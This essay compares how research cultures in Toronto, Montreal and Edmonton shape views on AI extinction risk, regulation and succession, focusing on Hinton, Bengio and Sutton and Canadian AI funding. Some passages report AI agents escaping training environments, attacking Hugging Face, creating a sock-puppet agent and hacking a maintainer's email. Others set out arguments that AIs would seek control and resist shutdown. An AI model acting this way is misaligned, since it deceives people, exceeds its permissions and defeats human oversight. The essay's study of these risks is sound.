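# How regional research cultures shaped attitudes toward AI risk

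## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or planning a route. Much of the research has come from a few cities, and researchers in those cities have taken different public positions on whether AI could end humanity, how far governments should regulate it, and whether machines should one day succeed us.

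The disagreement exists even within Canada, whose federal government funds three AI institutes through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy: the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal, and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. Outsiders tend to associate each institute with one scientist. Geoffrey Hinton co-founded Vector and is its chief scientific advisor. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila and moved from scientific director to scientific advisor in a change announced in March 2025 (Mila, 2025). Richard Sutton is Amii's chief scientific advisor. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so a lack of expertise can't explain their disagreement.

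At Amii's conference in May 2025, Sutton said that fear was behind calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power, and he likened those calls to speech restrictions and tariffs. Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*, noted that his counterparts in Toronto and Montreal, Hinton and Bengio, had both warned of catastrophe for humanity. The disagreement continued into September 2026, when Hinton said that an AI might work out intermediate goals "that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*) and Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of AI (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*).

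Three scientists whose institutes share a public funder disagree about whether AI threatens us. Each may have absorbed the habits of a different research community, or created those habits. Or they may just be three strong-minded people whose disagreement has nothing to do with the cities they work in.

### The basic terms

In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Loss of control matters as much to the definition as extinction, because a person can fear a world in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important.

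Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher from San Francisco, described a takeover in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots". He thought there was a high risk of this within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano said an ordinary person, or even Donald Trump, would have as little chance of stopping those systems as an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he defined the takeover without reference to deaths. A loss of control can also be small and short. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of closed training environments. Such an episode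 becomes existential only if it is very large and nobody can reverse it.

Succession means that the leading role in the world passes from humans to AI, whether people fear, accept or welcome the change. It overlaps with loss of control, but humans could in principle hand over that role gradually and willingly. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession is inevitable, but he also said that any such change should be voluntary, and he counted technologically augmented humans among the possible successors. Many who worry about existential risk also expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. People can therefore agree that machines will surpass humans and still disagree about whether that is bad.

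Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Phones use it to find every photograph of a particular person. Engineers show the network many labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what features such as noses look like. The network guesses a label for each picture, and a procedure compares the guess with the correct label and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to make the next guess a little better.

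Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to gain as much reward as it can. A puppy learns this way when it tries various things, gets a biscuit for sitting, and then sits more often. A program learning a video game does the same, with the score as the reward. It learns from the consequences of its own actions, whereas the photo network learns from examples that people have labelled.

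Engineers now routinely combine deep learning and reinforcement learning, and observers have sometimes ignored the difference between them. A profile of the Vector Institute in The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, listed Hinton, Bengio and Sutton as leading researchers in deep learning. But when Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, in 2026, he affirmed his belief in reinforcement learning and called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

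### Three accounts of research culture

A research culture consists of the problems, methods, heroes, funding habits and norms of speech that a research community shares. Norms of speech matter because they affect which views people hear. A colleague who brings up extinction over lunch sounds responsible in one department and unserious in another. Sociologists have studied such differences in other sciences and industries, and three of their accounts bear on AI. The accounts differ on where one culture ends and another begins.

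Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) distinguishes research cultures by field. She compared particle physicists at CERN, near Geneva, with a molecular biology group that began in Heidelberg, and asked how each came to know what it claimed to know. She concluded that affinity, necessity and historical coincidence had given the two sciences different machinery for producing knowledge, so it makes little sense to speak of one unified science. If coincidence plays a part, a habit may persist because of who happened to arrive first. Her account suggests that attitudes to AI risk would vary by research method, with reinforcement-learning researchers in London sounding more like their counterparts in Edmonton than like deep-learning researchers in the same building.

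In *Inside-Out*, AnnaLee Saxenian (1996) took the region as her unit of comparison and asked why the electronics industry of Silicon Valley recovered from the slump of the 1980s while its rival along Route 128, the ring road around Boston, did not. Both had grown out of postwar military spending and university research, and in 1975 they employed about the same number of people. Over the next fifteen years Silicon Valley firms added some 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as the firms around Boston. Saxenian rejected the obvious explanations because land and wages cost more in California, taxes hardly differed, and the Massachusetts downturn began while the value of military contracts there was still rising. The difference she found was in how people and companies were connected. Californian engineers changed employers easily and learned from competitors through informal talk, whereas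 the Boston companies prized secrecy and loyalty and did as much as possible in-house. New companies inherited these habits. Apollo, a Massachusetts computer maker, took its whole management team from one older local firm and built machines that were incompatible with everyone else's.

Saxenian was explaining jobs and sales, so applying her argument to opinions about AI is an analogy. If the analogy holds, local ties would shape people's views, and two cities with the same methods and the same funder could still come to disagree. She also objected to contrasting a "laid-back" California with a "buttoned-down" East, which is a useful warning against explaining a city's view of AI by its supposed temperament.

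Sheila Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling look at nations in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*. They use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a society's picture of the life and order that a technology will bring, a future seen as both attainable and worth pursuing. One of their examples is Hwang Woo-Suk, the South Korean cloning researcher who fabricated celebrated results. After his exposure, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give him and his team a second chance if they had the home-grown technology to do what he had claimed. Jasanoff and her co-authors think people interpreted the facts through hope for the nation's economic future, not that they were ignorant of them.

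Nuclear power gives a closer parallel. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) argues that the state in the United States presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and needed containment. In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", and the two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. AI researchers who call for regulation often compare AI to nuclear technology, as Bengio did when he asked for guardrails like those on nuclear arms, but the Korean case suggests that the comparison will not bring containment to mind everywhere. If Jasanoff's account is right, attitudes toward AI risk should differ most across national borders, with Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton close together and Beijing and the San Francisco Bay Area far apart.

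The Canadian disagreement already does not easily fit a purely national explanation. However, the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* ties imaginaries to the exercise of state power, and adds that other imaginaries, based on different ideas of the good life, often exist alongside them. National imaginaries may therefore be more useful for explaining how governments regulate AI than what three professors believe.

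### The questions put to each city

A fair comparison puts the same questions to every city, and keeps what might explain an attitude apart from the attitude itself.

| Side | Heading | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Founding paradigm | On which approach to AI did the community build its reputation? |
| Background | Funding | Who paid for the work, and did the payers want anything in particular? |
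| Background | Politics | What did governments hope for from AI, and what public arguments surrounded it? |
| Stance | Existential risk | Do members think AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of control? |
| Stance | Regulation | What should governments require, forbid or leave alone? |
| Stance | Succession | Should AI ever take the leading role, and would that be a loss? |

The three headings under "stance" need to stay separate because people combine them in unexpected ways, and someone's view on extinction can be a poor guide to the rest. Nicole Janssen, who co-runs the Edmonton company AltaML, called a 2023 statement on extinction risk "outlandish", yet agreed that policymakers should do more to ensure responsible development. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) found that several Canadian executives held similar views. Sutton rejects both the existential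 argument and mandatory safety requirements. Hinton, who does fear extinction, says that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

It is hard to tell whether a background factor came before the attitude it might explain. Funding can shape a view, but a view can also attract funding. Fortune (2026) reports that LawZero, the AI safety laboratory Bengio founded in Montreal, has backing from Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, both of which fund work on existential risk. Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, before LawZero existed, so the laboratory's funding cannot explain the opinion he expressed then. Knowing who funds an institute is therefore not enough to explain the views held there. Federal money also reaches Mila, Vector and Amii alike, while LawZero's donors back one laboratory in one of the three cities.

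### Where the comparison can go wrong

It is easy to mistake one eminent person's views for those of a whole city. Toronto is home to Hinton, but also to Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who debated the promise and risks of AI with him on stage there in 2025. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* records Frosst's joke about how hard it is to disagree in public with a Nobel laureate. If he was even slightly serious, dissent in Toronto is probably more common than the public record suggests. Hugo Larochelle, Bengio's former doctoral student, became Mila's scientific director in 2025. He called himself "vigilant" about some aspects of AI, but the priorities he set out in BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* were research quality, commercialisation and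 new startups.

People also move, so a city label indicates at best where someone did their formative work. Larochelle studied under both Hinton and Bengio. Sutton, whom people usually associate with Edmonton, launched Oak Lab in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Christiano came from San Francisco to give his warning in a lecture series named after Hinton.

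Public statements are an uncertain guide to private belief. They can leave out opinions that people share in private. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who said casually that once superintelligence arrives, he could see no option for humanity except rule by AI, though he did not prefer that outcome. This is one unnamed man, quoted by a writer who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so it cannot show how common the opinion is, but companies are unlikely to express it in press releases. Public statements can also exaggerate disagreement. After a 2023 government roundtable that included Hinton and Bengio, Janssen said the participants were less divided than their public disagreements might suggest. Bengio also thinks people overplay the split among scientists, according to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*.

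Signatures on joint statements are weaker evidence than they look, because they partly reflect who was invited to sign. The Logic (2023) describes a retired researcher in Mexico who received an email from the president of the Future of Life Institute with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", the last being Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. A missing name may mean that the person disagreed or was never invited. Statements also go out of date. In January 2026 Fortune called Bengio's turn towards optimism striking. By September he was speaking of losing control, and in November CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, found him no calmer. Quoting him without a date can therefore misrepresent his view.

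The choice of cities is a more serious problem, because a sample picked for its differences will make region look more important than it is. Toronto, Montreal, Edmonton, the Bay Area, London and Beijing attract comparison because their best-known researchers and institutions are known for different things. Pittsburgh, Zurich and Seoul also have strong AI research, but none is known for a particular view on extinction risk. With only six cases, it is also hard to separate three background factors, particularly when they occur together. In Edmonton, the famous person, the founding paradigm and the city are all associated with Sutton, so that case alone cannot show which of them shaped attitudes. Surveys that sample researchers without regard to fame avoid some of these problems.

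Geography may also be the wrong way to sort people. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, divide the debate by ideology into "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" who care about present harms such as biased policing software, and "warriors" who focus on national security and competition. They are not neutral, since they often side with the reformers and few people would call themselves "doomsayers". But their scheme leads to a different prediction from any regional one, because it puts Hinton and Bengio in the same camp regardless of where they work.

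## What the three Canadian cities share

Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton are the nearest thing this subject has to a controlled comparison. Their researchers share a federal government, and one programme, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, pays many of their leading professors. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a Toronto non-profit that funds slow and speculative science, largely with public money. It describes the chairs as long-term research funding for people at Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute.

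The comparison is imperfect because each province adds its own money and the federal government put its institutes where Hinton, Bengio and Sutton already worked.

### Money for an unfashionable idea

CIFAR began supporting AI in 1983 with a programme called AI, Robotics & Society. Funding for open-ended AI research had been shrinking elsewhere. According to Toronto Global, the region's investment agency, the American defence research agency DARPA turned to applied work in the early 1970s, and Britain cut its funding after the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that the results had fallen short of the promises. Fraser Mustard, who led CIFAR, saw the cuts as a chance to recruit researchers.

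Hinton moved to Canada in 1987 on a CIFAR fellowship. He worked on neural networks, while most AI researchers preferred symbolic reasoning, in which people write down facts and rules for a computer to apply. He described the two groups as "warring camps" in Observer's *Canada, an Early A.I. Hub, Fights to Stay Relevant* (2024). In 2004 CIFAR started a second programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which it later renamed Learning in Machines & Brains. Hinton directed it, Bengio and the French researcher Yann LeCun took part, and members met every year to present their ideas. Hinton told Observer that somebody had to pay for neural networks before they could do anything spectacular, and that this funding was much harder to get in the United States. Foteini Agrafioti, who ran the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, recalled in Hemmadi's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*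 (2022) that putting "deep learning" in an academic paper in those years "would kill your career".

Grants like these did not require a product, let alone an opinion about the future of AI. They rewarded persistence with an idea that most colleagues thought was wrong. Sutton shares that habit, saying in 2023 that he had "always been somewhat out of favour", and The Canadian Encyclopedia quotes him adding that contrarians in science often turn out to be right. Confidence in their own judgement may help to explain why all three speak so firmly, but it can't explain what they say, because it can lead a person to warn of catastrophe when colleagues are calm or to dismiss the danger when colleagues are alarmed.

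CIFAR's early role was also clearer in Toronto and Montreal than in Edmonton. Digital Journal (2026) credits CIFAR's 1983 programme with keeping Sutton at the University of Alberta, but Sutton did not mention CIFAR when he listed his reasons for going there, and Edmonton also had provincial money. The three cities have clearly had a common funder on similar terms only since 2017.

### Why Hinton and Sutton left the United States

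While teaching at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Hinton came to object to Ronald Reagan's foreign policy, including the mining of harbours in Nicaragua, where the United States was backing rebels against a left-wing government. He also objected to the Department of Defense paying for much of the AI research he was pursuing. "My wife and I were very fed up with the U.S.," he told Observer. Hinton, a socialist, and his wife Ros were planning to adopt two children from South America, and they disliked the idea of raising them in a country involved in a Latin American war (Onstad, 2018). Had he stayed, he would have had to accept funding from the Reagan administration, and he said he "preferred Canada" (Taipei Times, 2017).

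His objections to American politics were only part of why he moved to Canada. He told CIFAR that he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship", and told Global News that he liked Canadian society and its support for curiosity-driven research, even if the sums were small.

Sutton followed in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq. "It was a good time to leave," he told the Taipei Times. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, he gave three reasons in a 2019 interview: a tenured post, the strong colleagues the university was hiring, and his distaste for American politics. AI jobs were scarce at the time, and he had melanoma with a poor prognosis, though it later went into remission. Kennedy-Glans (2023) writes in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind* that politics decided the move. In these interviews Sutton complained about the war but did not mention military funding for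 research, so it would be a stretch to credit both men with the same principle about who should pay for AI.

Hinton, a socialist, and Sutton, a libertarian, both left the United States for Canada out of disgust with American wars. They came to disagree about what the state should do with AI. Hinton distrusted the Reagan administration but now wants governments to regulate AI, while Sutton told Hemmadi that he was "against government meddling in things". Sutton extends his libertarianism to AIs themselves, and told Kennedy-Glans that whether they should be free or tightly controlled is the same question as whether people should be. Bengio simply came back to Montreal, his home town.

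### The 2017 strategy

Canada's patient funding produced results, but the country then began to lose the researchers it had supported. In 2013, Google bought the start-up that Hinton had founded with two graduate students, and American companies hired his former students at salaries that universities could not match. "We all basically went to the U.S.," Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of those students, told Observer. University administrators and executives lobbied the federal government for help. The March 2017 federal budget gave CIFAR C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy, to recruit leading researchers and train new ones.

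David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, remembered "active regional lobbies" and said the challenge was how to accommodate Canadian regionalism. The solution was to have three institutes. Vector was new, while Mila and Amii grew out of existing university groups. Their finances always differed. The Taipei Times reported that Vector started with commitments of US$130 million, about half from the federal and provincial governments and the rest from companies such as Google, Nvidia, Scotiabank and Air Canada.

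By early 2022 the strategy had helped universities pay for 109 research chairs. Sutton said that the University of Alberta had grown from about 10 core AI faculty to 35 in five years. Although he evidently remained a libertarian, he volunteered to Hemmadi that the federal and provincial money had been well spent.

Leading researchers in all three cities also had corporate ties. In 2022 Hinton worked for Google, and Bengio had a role at ServiceNow, a Californian software company that had bought his start-up Element AI. Sutton spent most of his time at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had an office in Edmonton. The following year Hinton left Google, in part because he had come to see AI as an existential threat, and Google closed the Edmonton office.

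### What Ottawa wanted for its money

The purpose of federal spending has changed several times. Hemmadi gives the sums for 2017 and 2021, and The Logic gives those for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* gives the total for 2026 and notes that it includes previously announced measures.

| Year | Federal commitment | Main purpose |
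|---|---|---|
| 2017 | C$125 million | Recruit and keep leading researchers |
| 2021 | Up to C$443.8 million over ten years | Includes C$185 million for commercialisation and C$162.2 million for academic talent |
| 2024 | C$2 billion for computing, C$200 million for adoption, C$50 million for an AI safety institute, C$50 million for retraining | Computing capacity, with safety as a small new item |
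| 2026 | More than C$2 billion | Trust, adoption by business, and Canadian control of the technology |

Canada's attention to AI safety came late. The government introduced its first general AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022. It would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and ministers have since turned to narrower bills on privacy and online harm.

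The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has lasted longer. CIFAR runs a research programme for it under two co-directors, Nicolas Papernot of Vector and Catherine Régis of Mila. Hemmadi reports in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* that the government also appointed an advisory group on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, and added start-ups and large companies to its older AI council. All three leaders work in Toronto or Montreal, which fits the cities' reputations, but three appointments are too few to establish a pattern.

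Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, became Canada's first AI minister in 2025. "We have to own the rules and the tools," he said in a speech that September. He spoke mostly about the tools: incentives for investors, public purchases of Canadian software, and data centres under Canadian control. He held a thirty-day consultation and convened a task force to prepare a new strategy. In May 2026, at Amii's conference in Edmonton, he announced C$24 million for 42 new and renewed CIFAR chairs. Digital Journal reported that he also complained there of "AI smog", his term for American executives blaming AI for layoffs that he said resulted from their own over-hiring.

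*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Prime Minister Mark Carney presented on 4 June 2026, aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. Its chapter on protection deals mainly with privacy, children, deepfakes and biased algorithms. The chapter also adds C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and evaluate models, and promises cooperation with frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) on cyber and national security threats. Its listed actions do not include compulsory testing of such models before release. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, found no concrete timelines for safety regulation, and CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026) also called the strategy light on timelines and details.

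The strategy also honours Hinton, Bengio and Sutton together as the "three so-called godfathers of AI". The three disagree about AI risk, so the federal government's praise does not imply a particular view of it.

In September 2026, warnings about AI, some from the heads of the largest AI companies, set off an international argument in which President Donald Trump vehemently opposed their calls for action, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Carney suggested a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which monitors risks to the world's financial system. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts and said the new board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*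 (2026). This proposal goes well beyond anything in the June chapter on protection. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Canada also joined 19 other countries at the United Nations in calling for stronger oversight, while Washington rejected regulation.

Canada's domestic plans are more modest. Solomon has proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission that could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of a company's global revenue. According to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026), its remit would cover private-sector privacy and a new social media law. Those powers might hurt a large American company, but they concern data handling and user safety more than loss of control. The government's framework for data centres is voluntary.

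The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to proposed rules for chatbots and to a C$150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, which he called "very leading". Before adjusting for inflation, that investment exceeds the C$125 million that founded the whole Pan-Canadian Strategy, and it supports the research agenda of one scientist in one city. A comparison of the three cities can reasonably treat federal funding as constant for the period when the three men were forming their views, but much less so from 2026.

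Ottawa has since kept both aims. A National Council on AI, which Carney launched on 2 October, is to advise on speeding up adoption, building Canadian champions and making AI safer, according to the Government of Canada's page on its advisory bodies. In November, around the time Canada signed the Paris Call, a joint declaration on AI safety, Solomon voiced concern about the frontier of AI and called the safety of Canadians the "number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). A week later, Carney called the absence of global governance of AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

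### Do the warnings hold Canada back?

By then, some Canadian business figures had been complaining for a while that the country's most famous scientists were bad for its AI industry. *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem* (Patriquin, 2025) collected their views. Nicole Janssen of AltaML, who sits on a federal advisory council with Bengio, argued that talk of doom discourages Canadians from learning about AI, and that people who don't understand AI don't adopt it. She regards Hinton and Bengio as the main sources of that talk. Benjamin Bergen, the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, said that people with "no optimism for the future" should not work in technology.

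Rebecca Finlay, the Toronto-based head of the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco non-profit, was milder. She said that people valued the two scientists' commitment, but that the pair could take up only so much attention and others might need to lead the discussion of innovation.

Patriquin was partly persuaded. He recalled hearing Bengio say in April 2023 that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years, and pointed out that the two years had passed without such a disaster. Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to warn the public when they see significant risks and to help find solutions. He also disputed that safety and growth conflict, arguing that safe AI is trustworthy and reliable, which a lasting industry needs.

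The figures in the government's strategy give Janssen some support. In a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI systems. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government concluded that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on wider use. But nobody has shown that Hinton and Bengio lowered that trust. Their warnings also reached Germany and France, where small and medium-sized firms have adopted AI at two to three times the Canadian rate. The warnings could therefore explain Canada's lower rate only if Canadians listened to them much more closely than other people did.

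Statistics Canada also asked firms that do not use AI for their reasons, and 78 per cent said they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. That sounds more like indifference than dread, and the indifference predates the warnings. In 2011 Hinton offered BlackBerry, then Canada's best-known technology company, a free new speech-recognition system based on neural networks, but the company was not interested. He told Observer that big Canadian companies were "far too conservative". A Canadian investor also turned down Abraham Heifets, who founded the drug-discovery company Atomwise in 2012, because people had tried the idea twenty years earlier. The Taipei Times reported that Heifets got his funding in California from an investor who had already backed a couple of those earlier attempts.

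The complaint is therefore a weak explanation for slow adoption but good evidence of dissent. The critics include an Edmonton entrepreneur and a non-profit director in Toronto, Hinton's own city. They object to the warnings' effect on business and public debate, which is separate from whether the warnings are true.

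## Toronto and the neural-network school

Toronto became known in AI for neural networks that learn their own representations of the world. According to the National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton took the brain as his model and expected intelligence to emerge from large networks that learn patterns from experience, a view close to heresy when symbolic reasoning dominated the field.

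In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a small network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to name the relative. The inputs did not label anyone's nationality or generation. After training, one unit responded to whether a person was English or Italian, another to the person's generation, and another to the branch of the family, because those distinctions helped the network get the answers right. The training method, backpropagation, traces each error back through the network to find how much every connection contributed to it.

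Hinton sees today's language models as descendants of such experiments. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, dates his idea for uniting two rival theories of meaning to 1985. One theory holds that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words, and the other that it is a set of features. A network that learns features for each word and uses them to predict the next word combines the two. Hinton therefore insists that chatbots understand language, and he considers them more formidable than if they only repeated it.

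The method also makes systems harder to inspect. A programmer can reread the rules of a symbolic program, but someone who builds a neural network chooses the training data and procedure and ends up with billions of unlabeled connection strengths. The network can pick up behaviors that nobody programmed and that are hard to find by examining it.

### From learning to danger

Hinton's argument begins by comparing brains with digital machines. He told an audience at Queen's University in Ontario that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation, according to Stellar Moments. A person's knowledge is stored in the connections of one brain, and those connections would be useless in anyone else's. A teacher therefore has to put the knowledge into sentences, each of which carries very little information. A digital network's connection strengths are numbers in a file, so engineers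 can run thousands of identical copies, show each copy different data, and average the resulting changes. Every copy then benefits from what all of them learned.

Companies train large models in this way, so the advantage is real, but it applies only to identical copies during training. Companies usually freeze a model's connections before releasing it, and after that one copy has no information about what another has done unless a person or program passes on a note. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2026, they coordinated quickly, but still by leaving messages. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that six research groups traced such messages to at least ten other websites. Brains also need far less data than language models, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction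 of the words that a model requires. Copying explains how machines could come to know much more than any person, but not what they would do with that knowledge.

Hinton argues that an AI agent with a large task must set itself subgoals, just as anyone who wants to fly to Europe must first get to an airport. Control over money, computers or people would help with almost any task, so an agent could seek it whatever its task was. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish its task if it were off.

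In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, summarised by Ma, Hinton gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent one would conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. The example partly undermines the fear it illustrates, because a more intelligent AI would avoid the crudest misunderstanding. Hinton answers that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. He also thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done.

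Events in 2026 gave him better examples. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the public software site GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the code's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote of agents that had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". This is strong evidence that agents use deceit as a means to an end, but the evidence that they seek lasting power is much weaker. Both groups of agents were working on tasks people had set, and in the Hugging Face case the task was to exploit a software flaw. An agent that cheats to finish a task may have no use for control afterward.

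Hinton also claims that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. He compares human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". There are exceptions. Generals obey presidents who could not plan a battle, and company boards dismiss engineers whose work they could not do. But in those cases the two sides have roughly similar ability, need each other and live under the same law, and a superintelligence might meet none of those conditions. A better objection is that animals evolved to look after themselves, whereas people choose what to train AI systems for. Examples from nature are a reason to worry about control, but they can't show that it is impossible.

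Hinton told CNN in September that a "kill switch", the obvious safeguard, would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He had given a reason in 2023 on CBS's *60 Minutes*, where he said machines that have read everything people have written about manipulation will be very good at it, and a switch works only if someone is willing to press it.

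The argument depends mostly on the subgoal claim, because if that claim is false, a machine could know more than all of humanity and still follow instructions.

### What changed in 2023

When asked why he worked on AI, Hinton used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, saying that when something is "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. According to Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, he no longer says this and to some extent regrets his life's work.

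Hinton was making part of his present argument long before he became known for it. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and mentioned a baby's control over its mother as an exception. He could say this calmly because he did not expect such machines before 2070. At the Toronto lectures in November 2026, he told the audience that he and his peers had always assumed that networks smarter than humans would be a good thing, which does not entirely fit his remarks in 2015.

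In early 2023, Geoffrey Hinton stopped believing that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, as he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that May. He also began to suspect that artificial neural networks, which he had treated for decades as poor imitations of biological ones, had surpassed them. He told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so it might have a better way of learning.

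Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a CBS interview in late March, noted in CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, he had already called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. His resignation therefore made him freer to voice an opinion he had formed while working at Google.

The school's founding paradigm helps to explain Hinton's change of mind. Someone who had never compared machines with the brain would have had less reason to be shaken when they seemed to surpass it. But Hinton made the same comparison for forty years without campaigning about extinction, and several of his former students still make it without alarm.

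### His odds and his remedies

Hinton's estimates of the risk have varied. In July 2025 he gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He usually puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton's answer, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), was that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

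The bus example is a good reason to act on a 10 per cent risk, but it does not show Huang where the 10 per cent came from. Hinton more or less conceded this that same September, when he said that the risk of losing control was significant and that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood (2026), *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). In October, an *El País* headline about him included a figure of 1 per cent and the words "I'm not a doomer". The 1 per cent cannot be an estimate of the same thing as his 10 to 20 per cent, unless he changed his mind within days. In November he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating people (Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). It is safer to treat his numbers as a way of saying that the danger is serious than as measurements.

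On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton spoke about AI risk at a private briefing in Washington to which Senator Bernie Sanders had invited senators of both parties. He appeared with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The programme had no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

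Hinton said the senators responded best to a comparison with medicines. A drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is safe before selling it, and Hinton wants a similar requirement for AI companies, with independent evaluators testing their models. He left the briefing slightly more optimistic, but noted that senators who attend such a briefing already care more about AI risk than the rest of Congress, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October interview. In the same interview, he said that AI development will not stop because its benefits and the money behind it are too great. He does want it to slow down, and requiring approval before release would probably slow it, though he prefers to speak of steering.

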